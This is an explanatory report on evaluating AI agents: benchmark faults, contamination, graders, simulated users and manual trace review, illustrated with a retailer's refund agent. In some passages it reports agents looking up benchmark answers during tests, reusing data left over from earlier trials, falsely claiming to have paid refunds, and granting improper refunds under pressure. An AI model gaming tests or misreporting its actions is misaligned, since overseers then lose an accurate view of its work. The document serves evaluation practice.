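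The same data suggests that ranking models by tests passed may give a different order from ranking them by code quality. Maintainers reviewed similar numbers of test-passing changes from Claude Opus 4 (60), GPT-5 (61) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A team that cared about maintainable code could have learned this only by reading the code. These models are now well behind the best available, and METR found that most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so the gap may have narrowed since.

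### Faulty tasks and graders

Sometimes the benchmark itself is wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the way to find out is to read the traces, which they call logs. They did this with runs by 13 models on τ-bench Airline, the flight-booking part of τ-bench.

They began with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable agents failed relatively often. That pattern is suspicious because a hard but fair task should favour the better agent. They then gave two model judges the full trace and the expected answer, but not the official grade, and asked whether the run should have passed. Finally, they checked every question by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. In eight, the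 simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The doubling is dramatic, but it follows almost entirely from how rarely agents passed the faulty tasks. If x is their average pass^5 on those 25, then:

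(40.0 + x) / 2 = 20.8, so x = 1.6

Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails roughly doubles every agent's score and leaves their ranking mostly unchanged. The faults in τ-bench Airline therefore lowered scores substantially but probably had little effect on ranking. However, deleting the faulty tasks leaves only 25, so a pass^5 of 40% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to separate agents of similar quality.

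In the CORE-Bench case from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% because of both less strict grading and a freer scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues put the effect of the overly strict grading at 17%. If that means percentage points, most of the remaining 36 or so points presumably came from the scaffold. At 95%, CORE-Bench has little room left to distinguish newer models.

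It can also be hard to say whether the benchmark or the agent was wrong. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wanted to change a type of ticket that the airline doesn't allow passengers to change. The expected answer was to refuse. Opus 4.5 found that the policy allowed an upgrade to a class whose tickets could be changed, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic thinks the agent served the customer better than the expected answer did, but an airline that earns money from inflexible tickets might prefer the refusal. A public benchmark has to use the same expected answer for everybody, and a team's own managers may choose a different one.

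Faulty benchmark tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had earlier recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and experienced engineers, five to a task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). Many had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others had tests that covered too little, so incomplete solutions passed.

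By then, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. The agents' count puts only 72.6% of the tasks as sound, so even a model that solved every sound task must have passed some broken ones to reach that score. Broken tasks contributed at least 7.7 points by the agents' count and at least 14.4 by the engineers'. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro is not unusual. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

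### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark's tasks and answers often end up in the text that developers use to train models. This contamination lets a model score well by recalling answers instead of working them out. Roig recounts an early example in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the programming site Codeforces had published before September 5, 2021, but solved none of the easy problems it was tested on from after that date.

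Agents can also find the answers while taking the test. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which web-browsing agents visited the site that hosted the benchmark's data, and coding agents searched a project's history for the later fix. The retailer's next refund request has no published answer, so whatever a model gained in these ways disappears in deployment. Contamination raises scores, but it changes how models rank only if some benefited more than others. Outsiders can rarely check this because developers disclose little about their training data.

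Even with a fresh test, it is hard to measure how much old knowledge raises a model's score. Epoch had models play the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, which came out nearly a decade ago, and its sequel, which came out this year. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. This suggests that the model wasn't relying only on old knowledge, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison can't show how much that knowledge helped.

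Contamination has contributed to the retirement of SWE-bench Verified, a major coding benchmark. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were faulty, a rate it considered relatively low. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and badly designed tests had made the benchmark unsuitable for measuring the best models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). A high score on it is now weak evidence that one leading model writes better code than another.

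Saturation is a separate problem that mostly affects how models rank. Once several models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can't show which is better. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some do so faster. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, can still distinguish between strong models. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

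Benchmarks that have been around long enough for people to find their faults are often saturated and contaminated. A team can choose a newer one that leaves models room to improve, but it may have faults that no one will find until someone reads the traces.

### Averages that hide inconsistency

Even a sound, fresh benchmark usually reports an average, which can hide failures concentrated in one kind of request, such as the retailer's gift-card refunds. Qwen3 14B's overall score on KAMI varied by only 1.75 points across eight runs, but its scores on individual templates ranged from 0% to 100%. A team that saw only the steady average would not know whether the model could do the team's own task.

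Measures such as pass^5 show when an agent succeeds only some of the time, but they don't distinguish between kinds of failure. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of the sound airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules, and counted how often the agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant one.

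Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but the example is close to the retailer's situation. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer complains and a clerk can correct the mistake. An agent that gives refunds to customers who keep arguing loses money, and customers may tell each other about it. A benchmark that counts each of these as one failed task will rate the agents equally, even though the retailer would much prefer the one that wrongly refuses refunds.

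### Shortlisting models with public scores

Public scores are still useful for choosing a model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on many others, which is why an index such as Epoch's can put very different tests on a common scale. The broad order is often stable on private work too. When Zhong and colleagues ran four models on all 852 of the startup's tasks, GPT-5.5 came first, followed by Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini. This matched the order on the smaller set and what most buyers would have guessed. METR also says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

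Scores on the kind of work a team does are more useful to it than an overall score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch has since revised the overall figures, and Astra is still ahead. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used a new benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields and found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. The two groups used different tasks and found the same weakness in successive versions of the model, which is some evidence that rankings within a field carry over from one set of tasks to another.

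A team can trust a ranking more when the gap between scores is large. A three-point lead on Epoch's index became a tie on Epoch's own work, so a team should probably treat models that close as tied. A model far behind on every relevant benchmark is usually safe to leave out, although the KAMI results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B show that this sometimes excludes a good candidate. The retailer should also test any older or cheaper model it already has that seems to work, whatever its public score.

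Roig recommends testing in two stages. Each candidate first gets three runs of 20 samples per task template, and the best two or three then get nine more runs. With ten candidates and three finalists, this takes 1,140 attempts per template, compared with 2,400 for testing every candidate in full. If public scores reduce the ten candidates to five, the total falls to 840. The retailer still needs its own refund requests for these tests, along with the right answer to each.

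## How do teams build and maintain their own test sets?

The retailer can build a private test set from complaints in its support queue about refunds that never arrived. Anthropic's guide advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and from whatever developers already check by hand before a release. That is enough at first, according to the guide, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Many teams delay because they think they need hundreds of tasks.

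If the refund agent passes 80% of 40 tasks, each run once, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 6 percentage points. If the team tested two versions on separate 40-task sets, it could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Testing both versions on the same tasks removes some of the noise. A set this small can show that a new prompt stopped the false "refund issued" messages, but not that mistakes fell from 3% to 2%.

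Tasks taken from failures are harder than ordinary requests, so failing 30% of them doesn't mean the agent mishandles 3,000 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly requests. The team needs a separate random sample of requests to estimate the overall failure rate, which a release decision depends on.

Lyu and colleagues found that some teams building coding agents write their tests before they build the agent. The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organizations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80. One interviewee said that a team without evaluation is "completely blind", and another described building benchmarks for "almost every feature". Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies, so smaller firms may do much less.

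### Three refund tasks

The retailer's first three tasks might look like this:

| Task | Starting state | Required outcome | Required in the trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cracked kettle | $64 kettle, delivered six days ago, card on file expired | no refund recorded as paid, case open for a clerk | eligibility check before the payment attempt |
| Double charge | one $38 toaster, charged twice | one $38 refund, against the second charge | eligibility check on that charge before payment |
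| Late claim | $45 lamp, reported broken 41 days after delivery | no refund, case passed to a clerk | order, policy and eligibility checked before refusing |

Code can check everything in the last two columns. A model judge, which the team has compared with human reviewers, can check whether the reply is honest and clear.

Anthropic judges a task by whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run. The kettle task might fail this test at first, because one clerk may think the agent should ask for another card while a second thinks it should hand the case over. The retailer has to choose one rule and put it in both the agent's instructions and the grader. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked for it in one particular location.

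Next, the team writes a reference solution, which is a known correct run that passes every grader. For the toaster, an engineer could make the right tool calls by hand and confirm that the graders accept the result. This proves the task is solvable. If a strong model fails all of many trials on a task, Anthropic suspects the task before the model. A reference solution can't show that the graders reject bad runs, so the team should also run the graders on the original kettle trace, with its false message, and check that it fails.

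Each trial needs a fresh copy of the database. Otherwise, in the toaster task, the agent refunds the duplicate charge in the first trial and leaves the refund in the database. In the second trial, the agent sees that refund and correctly declines to issue another, which the grader counts as a failure. Leftover data can also help an agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the code history from earlier trials.

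The test set includes the lamp task because an agent that approved every refund would score well on a set containing only valid ones. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app, and needed tests both for questions that required a search and for questions the model could answer without one.

A test that only checks the database for a refund can't distinguish an agent that correctly refused one from an agent that crashed or refused every customer without looking anything up. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires "investigated non-action", meaning that the agent must find out why it should not act and then refrain from acting. On 175 such cases, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code succeeded 63.4% of the time, and the best of ten model-and-scaffold pairs succeeded 72.6%. The same Claude pair scored 97.7% on a separate set of 86 cases where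 it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. The cases differ, so the gap is only a rough measure, but a team that tests an agent by asking "Should we pay this?" will probably overestimate how well it investigates.

### Checking the final state without fixing the route

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the usual way to grade such tasks, which τ-bench also uses. The benchmark's designers write a correct sequence of tool calls, and running it produces a target database. The agent passes if its own run leaves the database in an equivalent state, even if it made different tool calls. In the toaster task, code would check for exactly one refund of $38 against the second charge.

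Anthropic's warning against graders that require a fixed sequence of tool calls is especially relevant when the team changes models. A new model might make the same correct decisions in a different order. A grader that required the old order would fail it, and the team would spend a day investigating failures that no customer would notice.

Comparing final states can also be too strict. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts reviewed 496 runs from four public tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official grade on 92 (18.5%). Some graders required one sequence of calls or an exact match to the expected state, some had wrong reference answers, and others passed runs in which the agent had changed nothing. The review took 89 hours of expert time, or about 11 minutes per run. At that rate, checking one run of each of 50 tasks would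 take the retailer about nine hours.

In a test where the agent must issue a refund, a grader that compares the whole database can fail a good run because the agent added a harmless note to the customer's account. If the grader checks only the refund, it will pass an agent that also cancelled the customer's next order. A reasonable compromise is to specify the refund exactly, list the records that must not change, and ignore the rest.

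A grader also can't tell from the final state whether the agent had good reason to pay. Lin and colleagues therefore record which facts the agent had established before each action and what each fact was about. Learning that the first charge was $38 doesn't establish the amount of the second, even if the two match. With this record, the grader can confirm that the eligibility check before payment covered the right charge.

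Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend running the state checks first, using a model judge only for qualities such as clarity, and not letting it override a failed check. On their own benchmark, graders built this way agreed with experts 95.5% of the time. That is higher than the roughly 81.5% in the audit, but the tasks were different and the team was assessing its own design.

### Capability and regression suites

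Anthropic uses separate test suites to measure whether an agent has learned to do something new and whether it can still do what it did before. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent often fails, so its pass rate starts low. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%.

Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite as the agent improves. On the kettle task, the agent might at first pass two trials out of ten, then all ten after the team adds a check between the payment attempt and the reply. That is decent evidence of a real improvement, because an agent with a 75% success rate would pass ten in a row only about 6% of the time. The team then moves the task to the regression suite and reruns it after later changes to check that the false message hasn't returned.

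Even a good agent will sometimes fail a regression test. If it passes each of 100 tasks 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect run is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A team that blocked a release after any failure would therefore reject most good versions. The team can instead rerun each failed task several times and investigate those that keep failing. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had seen the same model and scaffold get different scores on consecutive runs, and concluded that "the regression test itself is broken". Repeated trials also add cost, since 200 tasks with five trials each require 1,000 runs per change. Teams in the study reduced this cost by using representative subsets and smaller models, and by running the suite in stages.

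Anthropic's guide describes three companies that built such tests, including Descript and Bolt. Anthropic supplies the models and published the accounts itself, so the accounts are better as illustrations than as evidence that the tests helped. Descript, whose agent edits video, graded whether the agent avoided breaking anything, did what the user asked, and did it well. The company moved from manual grading to model judges, which people periodically recalibrate, and now runs separate test suites for quality and regressions. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started building tests only after the agent was in wide use. In three months it built a system that inspects the generated code, has browser agents try out the apps, and uses model judges for qualities such as following instructions.

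Claude Opus 4.5 initially seemed unimpressive to Qodo, a code-review company, because the company's tests were too easy. They asked for code in a single attempt, while the model had improved mainly on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new set of agent tasks, which showed the improvement more clearly. This explanation is plausible, but also convenient for the company selling the model. A team that changes its tests after a disappointing result should also run the old model on the new tests.

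### Simulated customers

The kettle task needs someone to answer the agent's questions. A fixed script fails as soon as the agent asks something unexpected, so many teams have a second model play the customer, following written instructions. The simulated customer can hold hundreds of conversations overnight, and the team can tell it to be vague, change its mind or keep arguing for a refund.

Simulated customers tend to be too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The same GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote very short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for the GPT-4o simulator. Simulators also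 tended to supply details such as the order number before the agent asked. Prompting one model to imitate the human habits the researchers had found brought some of its habits closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If the retailer upgraded its agent and its simulator at the same time, it could mistake a more helpful simulated customer for a better agent.

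Seshadri and colleagues also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal this gap. Simulation also underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five simulated runs but succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Some of that difference is probably an artifact, because the researchers picked those tasks for their failures in simulation, and the agent would likely have succeeded on a few if the simulations had been rerun.

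Failures also had different causes. The researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failed conversations with simulators but only 24% of those with people, where the customer was more often at fault. A team that relied on simulation might therefore spend its time correcting tool calls when it should be teaching the agent to handle confused customers. But the participants were acting out written instructions, and real customers are less likely to forget details such as which product broke.

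People's verdicts also differed from the automatic grades. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed τ-bench's final-state check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement reflects faulty tasks in the benchmark. Some is to be expected, since a customer who receives a refund against company policy has good reason to call the conversation a success.

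The researchers suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set to see whether the ranking of agents holds. Teams can also reuse real conversations. *TraceDance* (2026) cuts recorded runs just before the agent did something undesirable and grades what a new model does next. Before release, OpenAI has a candidate model write new replies to past conversations. These methods don't need a simulated customer for that next turn, but they can't show how the customer would have responded to it.

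### Tests that teams trust because they exist

Of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether their agent's output was good. They often graded the agent with tests written for another purpose. One said, "The tests already exist, so people use those existing standards." Such tests can be incomplete or out of date, and they may reject a solution that is better than the one the test's author had in mind.

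Even well-used tests miss bugs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), OpenAI's Codex examined 20,375 programming solutions that had passed the official tests and found verified bugs in 589 of them, or about 3%.

If a retailer uses old support tickets as its answer key, some of the answers may be wrong under its current rules. Last year's clerks may have followed a different policy, and some probably paid late claims out of kindness. An agent would have to break the current rules to pass a test based on one of those claims. An expert should decide each expected result under the current rules and treat the old decision as a suggestion.

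The set also needs upkeep. If the retailer cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, some correct answers change. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends versioning tasks, environments and graders together and retiring stale tasks. In its audit, seven recorded failures (4.7%) came from broken tasks, including some that sent agents to search engines that no longer worked. Anthropic found that maintenance went best when a dedicated team owned the infrastructure, while product teams and domain experts contributed most of the tasks.

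In Lyu and colleagues' survey, about 78% of respondents rated layered, regularly updated evaluation as effective, and 75% said the same of deciding how to check the work before assigning it. These are opinions rather than measured benefits, and 55 of the 80 respondents came from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies.

### When the provider updates the model

An agent's behaviour can change even if its team changes nothing, because another company runs the model. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". Their interviewees described provider updates that made an agent better or worse overnight.

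A suspected update is hard to prove. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could have had the same effect. To tell the two apart, a team would need stored results from many earlier trials of the same task. If the agent passed 49 of 50 trials and then only six of the next ten, something has probably changed.

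*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a frozen regression suite and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the reference documents change. The comparison checks for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, and ignores harmless changes in wording. An unannounced update won't trigger a run, so the retailer should also run the suite on a schedule.

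A better model can also create work. Interviewees had built rules and fallbacks to compensate for an older model's weaknesses, then found that these held back its successor. A test set lets a team try the new model with and without each rule. Anthropic says that teams with test sets can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them spend weeks testing. Anthropic sells models, so it benefits from quick upgrades, but its reasoning is sound.

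### Can agents write the tests?

If agents could build these test sets, cost would be a much weaker reason for not having one. A team at Amazon Web Services tried to automate part of the work. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked models to write evaluation code for 20 agents, once from a general request and once from a specific one, which made 40 attempts per method. An attempt counted as a success if the code ran first time and produced meaningful results. The results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

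| Method | Successes out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Single prompt | 7 (17.5%) |
| Coding assistant with source code only | 24 (60%) |
| Coding assistant with source code and traces | 14 (35%) |
| The same, with a planning stage first | 12 (30%) |
| EvalAgent, which adds written guidance and code templates | 26 (65%) |

EvalAgent, the team's own system, succeeded on only two more attempts than the source-only method. But according to the paper, some of the source-only successes ran on stand-in data instead of real agent behaviour. Those should have counted as failures under the paper's definition, so the source-only method's 60% success rate is probably too high. Three experts compared EvalAgent's evaluations with those from the planning method and preferred EvalAgent's 79.5% of the time.

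About a third of EvalAgent's evaluations still needed manual debugging. Most of the faults were minor, and nine of its 14 failures came from one mishandled setting in a software library. Fixing that error would have raised the success rate to an estimated 87.5%. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

Evaluation code that runs but measures the wrong thing is more worrying than code that fails to run. One generated evaluation scored travel plans by counting action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored the same as a detailed plan for a visit. The plan for another called for expert ratings from 1 to 5, but its code only searched for keywords. The success rate doesn't measure whether an evaluation's verdicts are correct. The study also supplied the recorded runs, so it didn't test whether a model can choose good tasks.

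Research on ordinary software suggests that tests written by newer models still miss too many faults. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications, asked them for complete test suites, and ran the suites on copies of each program with one planted fault. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the faults and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, although about 95% of their tests were valid. When the same agents wrote the programs, their code passed about 92% of the reference tests. The agents understood the specifications but often failed to test the combinations of inputs that would expose a fault.

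The benchmark is somewhat harsh because it includes only faults that the reference tests catch and gives no credit for finding others. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026) using coverage, a group of measures of how much of a program the tests run. Agents far exceeded human-written suites, partly by writing more tests, though quality fell sharply in larger projects. The two findings are compatible because a test can run a line of code without detecting that its result is wrong.

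Coding agents also helped build TestSuiteBench's reference suites, starting from tests the programs' developers had written. Agents may therefore be more useful for extending a good test set than for starting one. For the retailer, an agent could turn the toaster task into twenty variants with different amounts, dates and payment methods, and write the code that checks each refund. A person would still have to decide what should happen when the card has expired, and check that the variants include the awkward cases.

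## How does manual trace review work, and how consistent are reviewers?

A team can only write tests for failures it knows about, and the most direct way to find them is to read traces. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call this error analysis and rank it above every other evaluation activity. They teach a course on evaluating AI products, so they have a stake in the method, and their advice rests on experience rather than a controlled comparison. But the steps are simple, and a team can find out in a day or two whether they reveal anything useful.

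### Reading traces and counting failures

Someone who knows the job, such as the retailer's head of customer service, reads a varied set of traces and writes a free-form note about anything that went wrong. Husain and Shankar call this "open coding", a term from qualitative research. The team then groups similar notes into failure types ("axial coding"), counts the traces of each type, and decides what to fix. The reviewer keeps reading until new traces stop adding failure types or changing the existing ones. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 traces.

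A reviewer who is new to the method should note only the first failure in each trace, because, as Bakshi (2025) explains in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, mistakes often cascade. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, it will probably also read the wrong policy and refund the wrong amount, and three notes would make one mistake look like three. But the rule can also hide unrelated failures. If the agent skips the eligibility check and later says it paid a refund when it didn't, the notes will mention only the skipped check, although fixing that wouldn't stop the false claim. Husain and Shankar suggest recording every independent failure when there is time.

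The retailer's count might look like this, with invented figures:

| Failure type | Traces out of 100 | Cost of each | Cost per 100 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for an order number the customer already gave | 9 | $1 | $9 |
| Claims a refund that it never paid | 4 | $12 | $48 |
| Pays a claim made after the 30-day limit | 2 | $45 | $90 |

The most common failure costs the least, so the team should probably start with one of the others. But two late claims in 100 traces are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, which would cost between $11 and $317 per 100 requests. To narrow that range before redesigning anything, the team could run code to compare delivery and refund dates across the whole week's records.

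Models can do part of the reading. Husain and Shankar now suggest annotating the first 30 traces by hand, then having an agent search the rest for similar failures, with the reviewer accepting or rejecting each suggestion. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026) explains that suggestions made before the reviewer has annotated those 30 traces could bias them, and they might then miss failures that depend on knowing the product. Models can also overlook types of failure. Bakshi describes a course lesson in which ChatGPT grouped a set of notes and left out the failure type "Did not invoke tool". Partly for this reason, the course has people assign notes to the suggested categories by hand.

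Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that updates the list of failure types as the reviewer works, checks earlier traces for each new type, and picks the next traces to read. A person still decides what counts as a failure. Husain warns against the common shortcut of writing the scoring criteria before looking at any data.

### Choosing which traces to read

In a random sample, every request has the same chance of selection, so the counts estimate how often each failure happens. But reviewers spend most of their time reading traces with no failures. If the refund agent fails on 3% of requests, 100 random traces will contain about three failures. Reviewers find more failures per hour in targeted samples, but those samples don't accurately represent all requests.

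Sampling by complaint finds problems that customers notice and dislike, but it misses the late claims that the agent wrongly paid, because customers don't complain about receiving $45. Sampling by length finds confused conversations and repeated tool calls, but it can miss skipped eligibility checks, because skipping the check makes the trace shorter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) therefore suggests also reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, along with runs that hit tool errors or came close to a step limit.

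A team can also read the traces that a model judge scores with low confidence. These tend to be ambiguous cases, such as a photograph that may or may not show a crack. This method can miss failures that the judge scores with high confidence. For example, an agent may falsely announce a refund in a confident tone, and a judge that sees only the reply could pass it with high confidence. Husain and Shankar similarly warn in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025) that any classifier used to flag failures will favor the problems it can already detect. They recommend including some random traces in every batch.

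Mixing the two kinds of sample is fine as long as the team weights the results. Suppose software flags 200 of a week's 10,000 traces, and a reviewer reads all 200 plus 100 random traces from the other 9,800. The reviewer finds 60 failures among the flagged traces and two among the rest. That is 62 failures in 300 traces, or 21%, but the estimated failure rate for the week is much lower:

(60 + 9,800 × 2/100) / 10,000 = 2.6%

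About three quarters of the estimated failures are in traces that the software did not flag. The estimate for unflagged traces is imprecise because it depends on only two traces, but a team that read only flagged traces would have no estimate of these failures.

For rare and serious failures, the rate may not matter much. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. A person can easily confirm each suspected case, so the search should flag too many traces rather than too few. Reviewers can save time by reading only part of a trace. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests looking at the start and end of some traces, or at about five turns on either side of the moment of interest.

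### What a spot check can miss

If a failure affects a share p of requests, the probability that it appears at least once in n random traces is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a team needs to read about 3/p traces. For a 1% failure, which would affect 100 of the retailer's customers every week, that means 300 traces, or 15 hours at three minutes each. For a 0.1% failure it means 3,000 traces and 150 hours. (The same arithmetic in reverse gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean sample.)

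These figures are optimistic because they assume that one example is enough. A reviewer may dismiss a single odd trace and recognize the problem only on seeing it again, and a failure that occurs in 1% of traces has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in 100. The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. A reviewer who notices half of them has a 39% chance of finding a failure with that 1% rate in 100 traces, instead of 63%.

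When new traces stop revealing new failure types, the team has probably found the common ones, but it may still have missed several that each affect dozens of customers a week. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, advise a team that finds few problems in a random sample to write requests that deliberately test the agent's rules. For example, a retailer could send fifty late claims to a test copy of the agent, which would reveal more about how it handles them than a thousand ordinary traces.

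### Two reviewers of a job-interview agent

Reviewers also disagree about what they see. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) measured how much this mattered for Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They used a nine-part checklist that included conversation structure, delays, audio quality and freezes. Zhang and Esposito averaged the scores for the nine parts into one index.

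Reviewer A worked on every batch, alone until May 21. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch, and a third reviewer scored only 47 recordings. Within the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's, based on the spread of scores across individual recordings. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

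B was stricter than A on some measures but not on others. B scored delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. B also flagged fewer critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session, by about 2.2 percentage points within the same batches. The reviewers largely agreed on whether an event had happened, such as the video freezing, but disagreed on questions of degree, such as how long a pause was too long. The retailer will probably see the same pattern. Two clerks will usually agree on whether the agent checked eligibility, but may not agree on whether its reply was considerate.

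When B joined, the average score fell for reasons that had nothing to do with the agent. On August 10, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, which lowered the batch average by:

(112/260) × 0.79 ≈ 0.34

Since May 9, when A was working alone, the agent had improved by an estimated 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the adjusted index rose by 0.53, while the raw scores showed almost no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month). A manager looking only at the raw chart would have seen little sign of improvement from five months of engineering.

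### How overlapping reviewers make the correction possible

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the sum of the agent's reliability at the time, the reviewer's severity, and noise:

score = reliability + severity + noise

All reviewers in a batch score the same agent, so the average gap between A's and B's scores within a batch estimates the difference in their severity. Adjusting B's scores by that difference puts them on A's scale and allows the batches to be compared. A and B needed to watch recordings from the same batch, but not the same recordings. If A had left on the day B arrived, no calculation could have shown whether lower scores came from a harsher reviewer or a worse agent.

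The method assumes that neither reviewer got harder interviews and that the gap between their scores stayed constant. The gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, more than chance would explain, but B scored lower than A in every batch and the variation had no trend. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose slightly faster than the adjusted index, so the improvement doesn't depend on the correction being exactly right.

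The improvement in scores might still partly reflect a change in who was being interviewed. Software jobs grew from 17% to 27% of interviews in the spring, and the share of applicants referred by someone they knew fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's. Zhang and Esposito think this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because scores rose in the areas that engineers had worked on. Conversation structure improved most, and the share of interviews that lost points for it fell from 63% to 23%.

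The index also did not reflect a temporary rise in critical failures, which went from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% by August. The index and the rate of critical failures both rose after a large release on April 12, so a team that watched only the index would have thought the release was a success. Some of the critical failures may have been faults in the recordings, because a bug could overwrite the video when an applicant reconnected.

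Support tickets provided a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, the number of interview-related tickets hardly changed, while tickets about technical issues grew and interview volume roughly doubled. Interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets, and by about 7% a month per interview. Applicants don't report every failure, so the tickets are better evidence that the agent improved than of how much it improved. They also don't show that the reviews caused the improvement, since micro1 had no comparable unreviewed agent.

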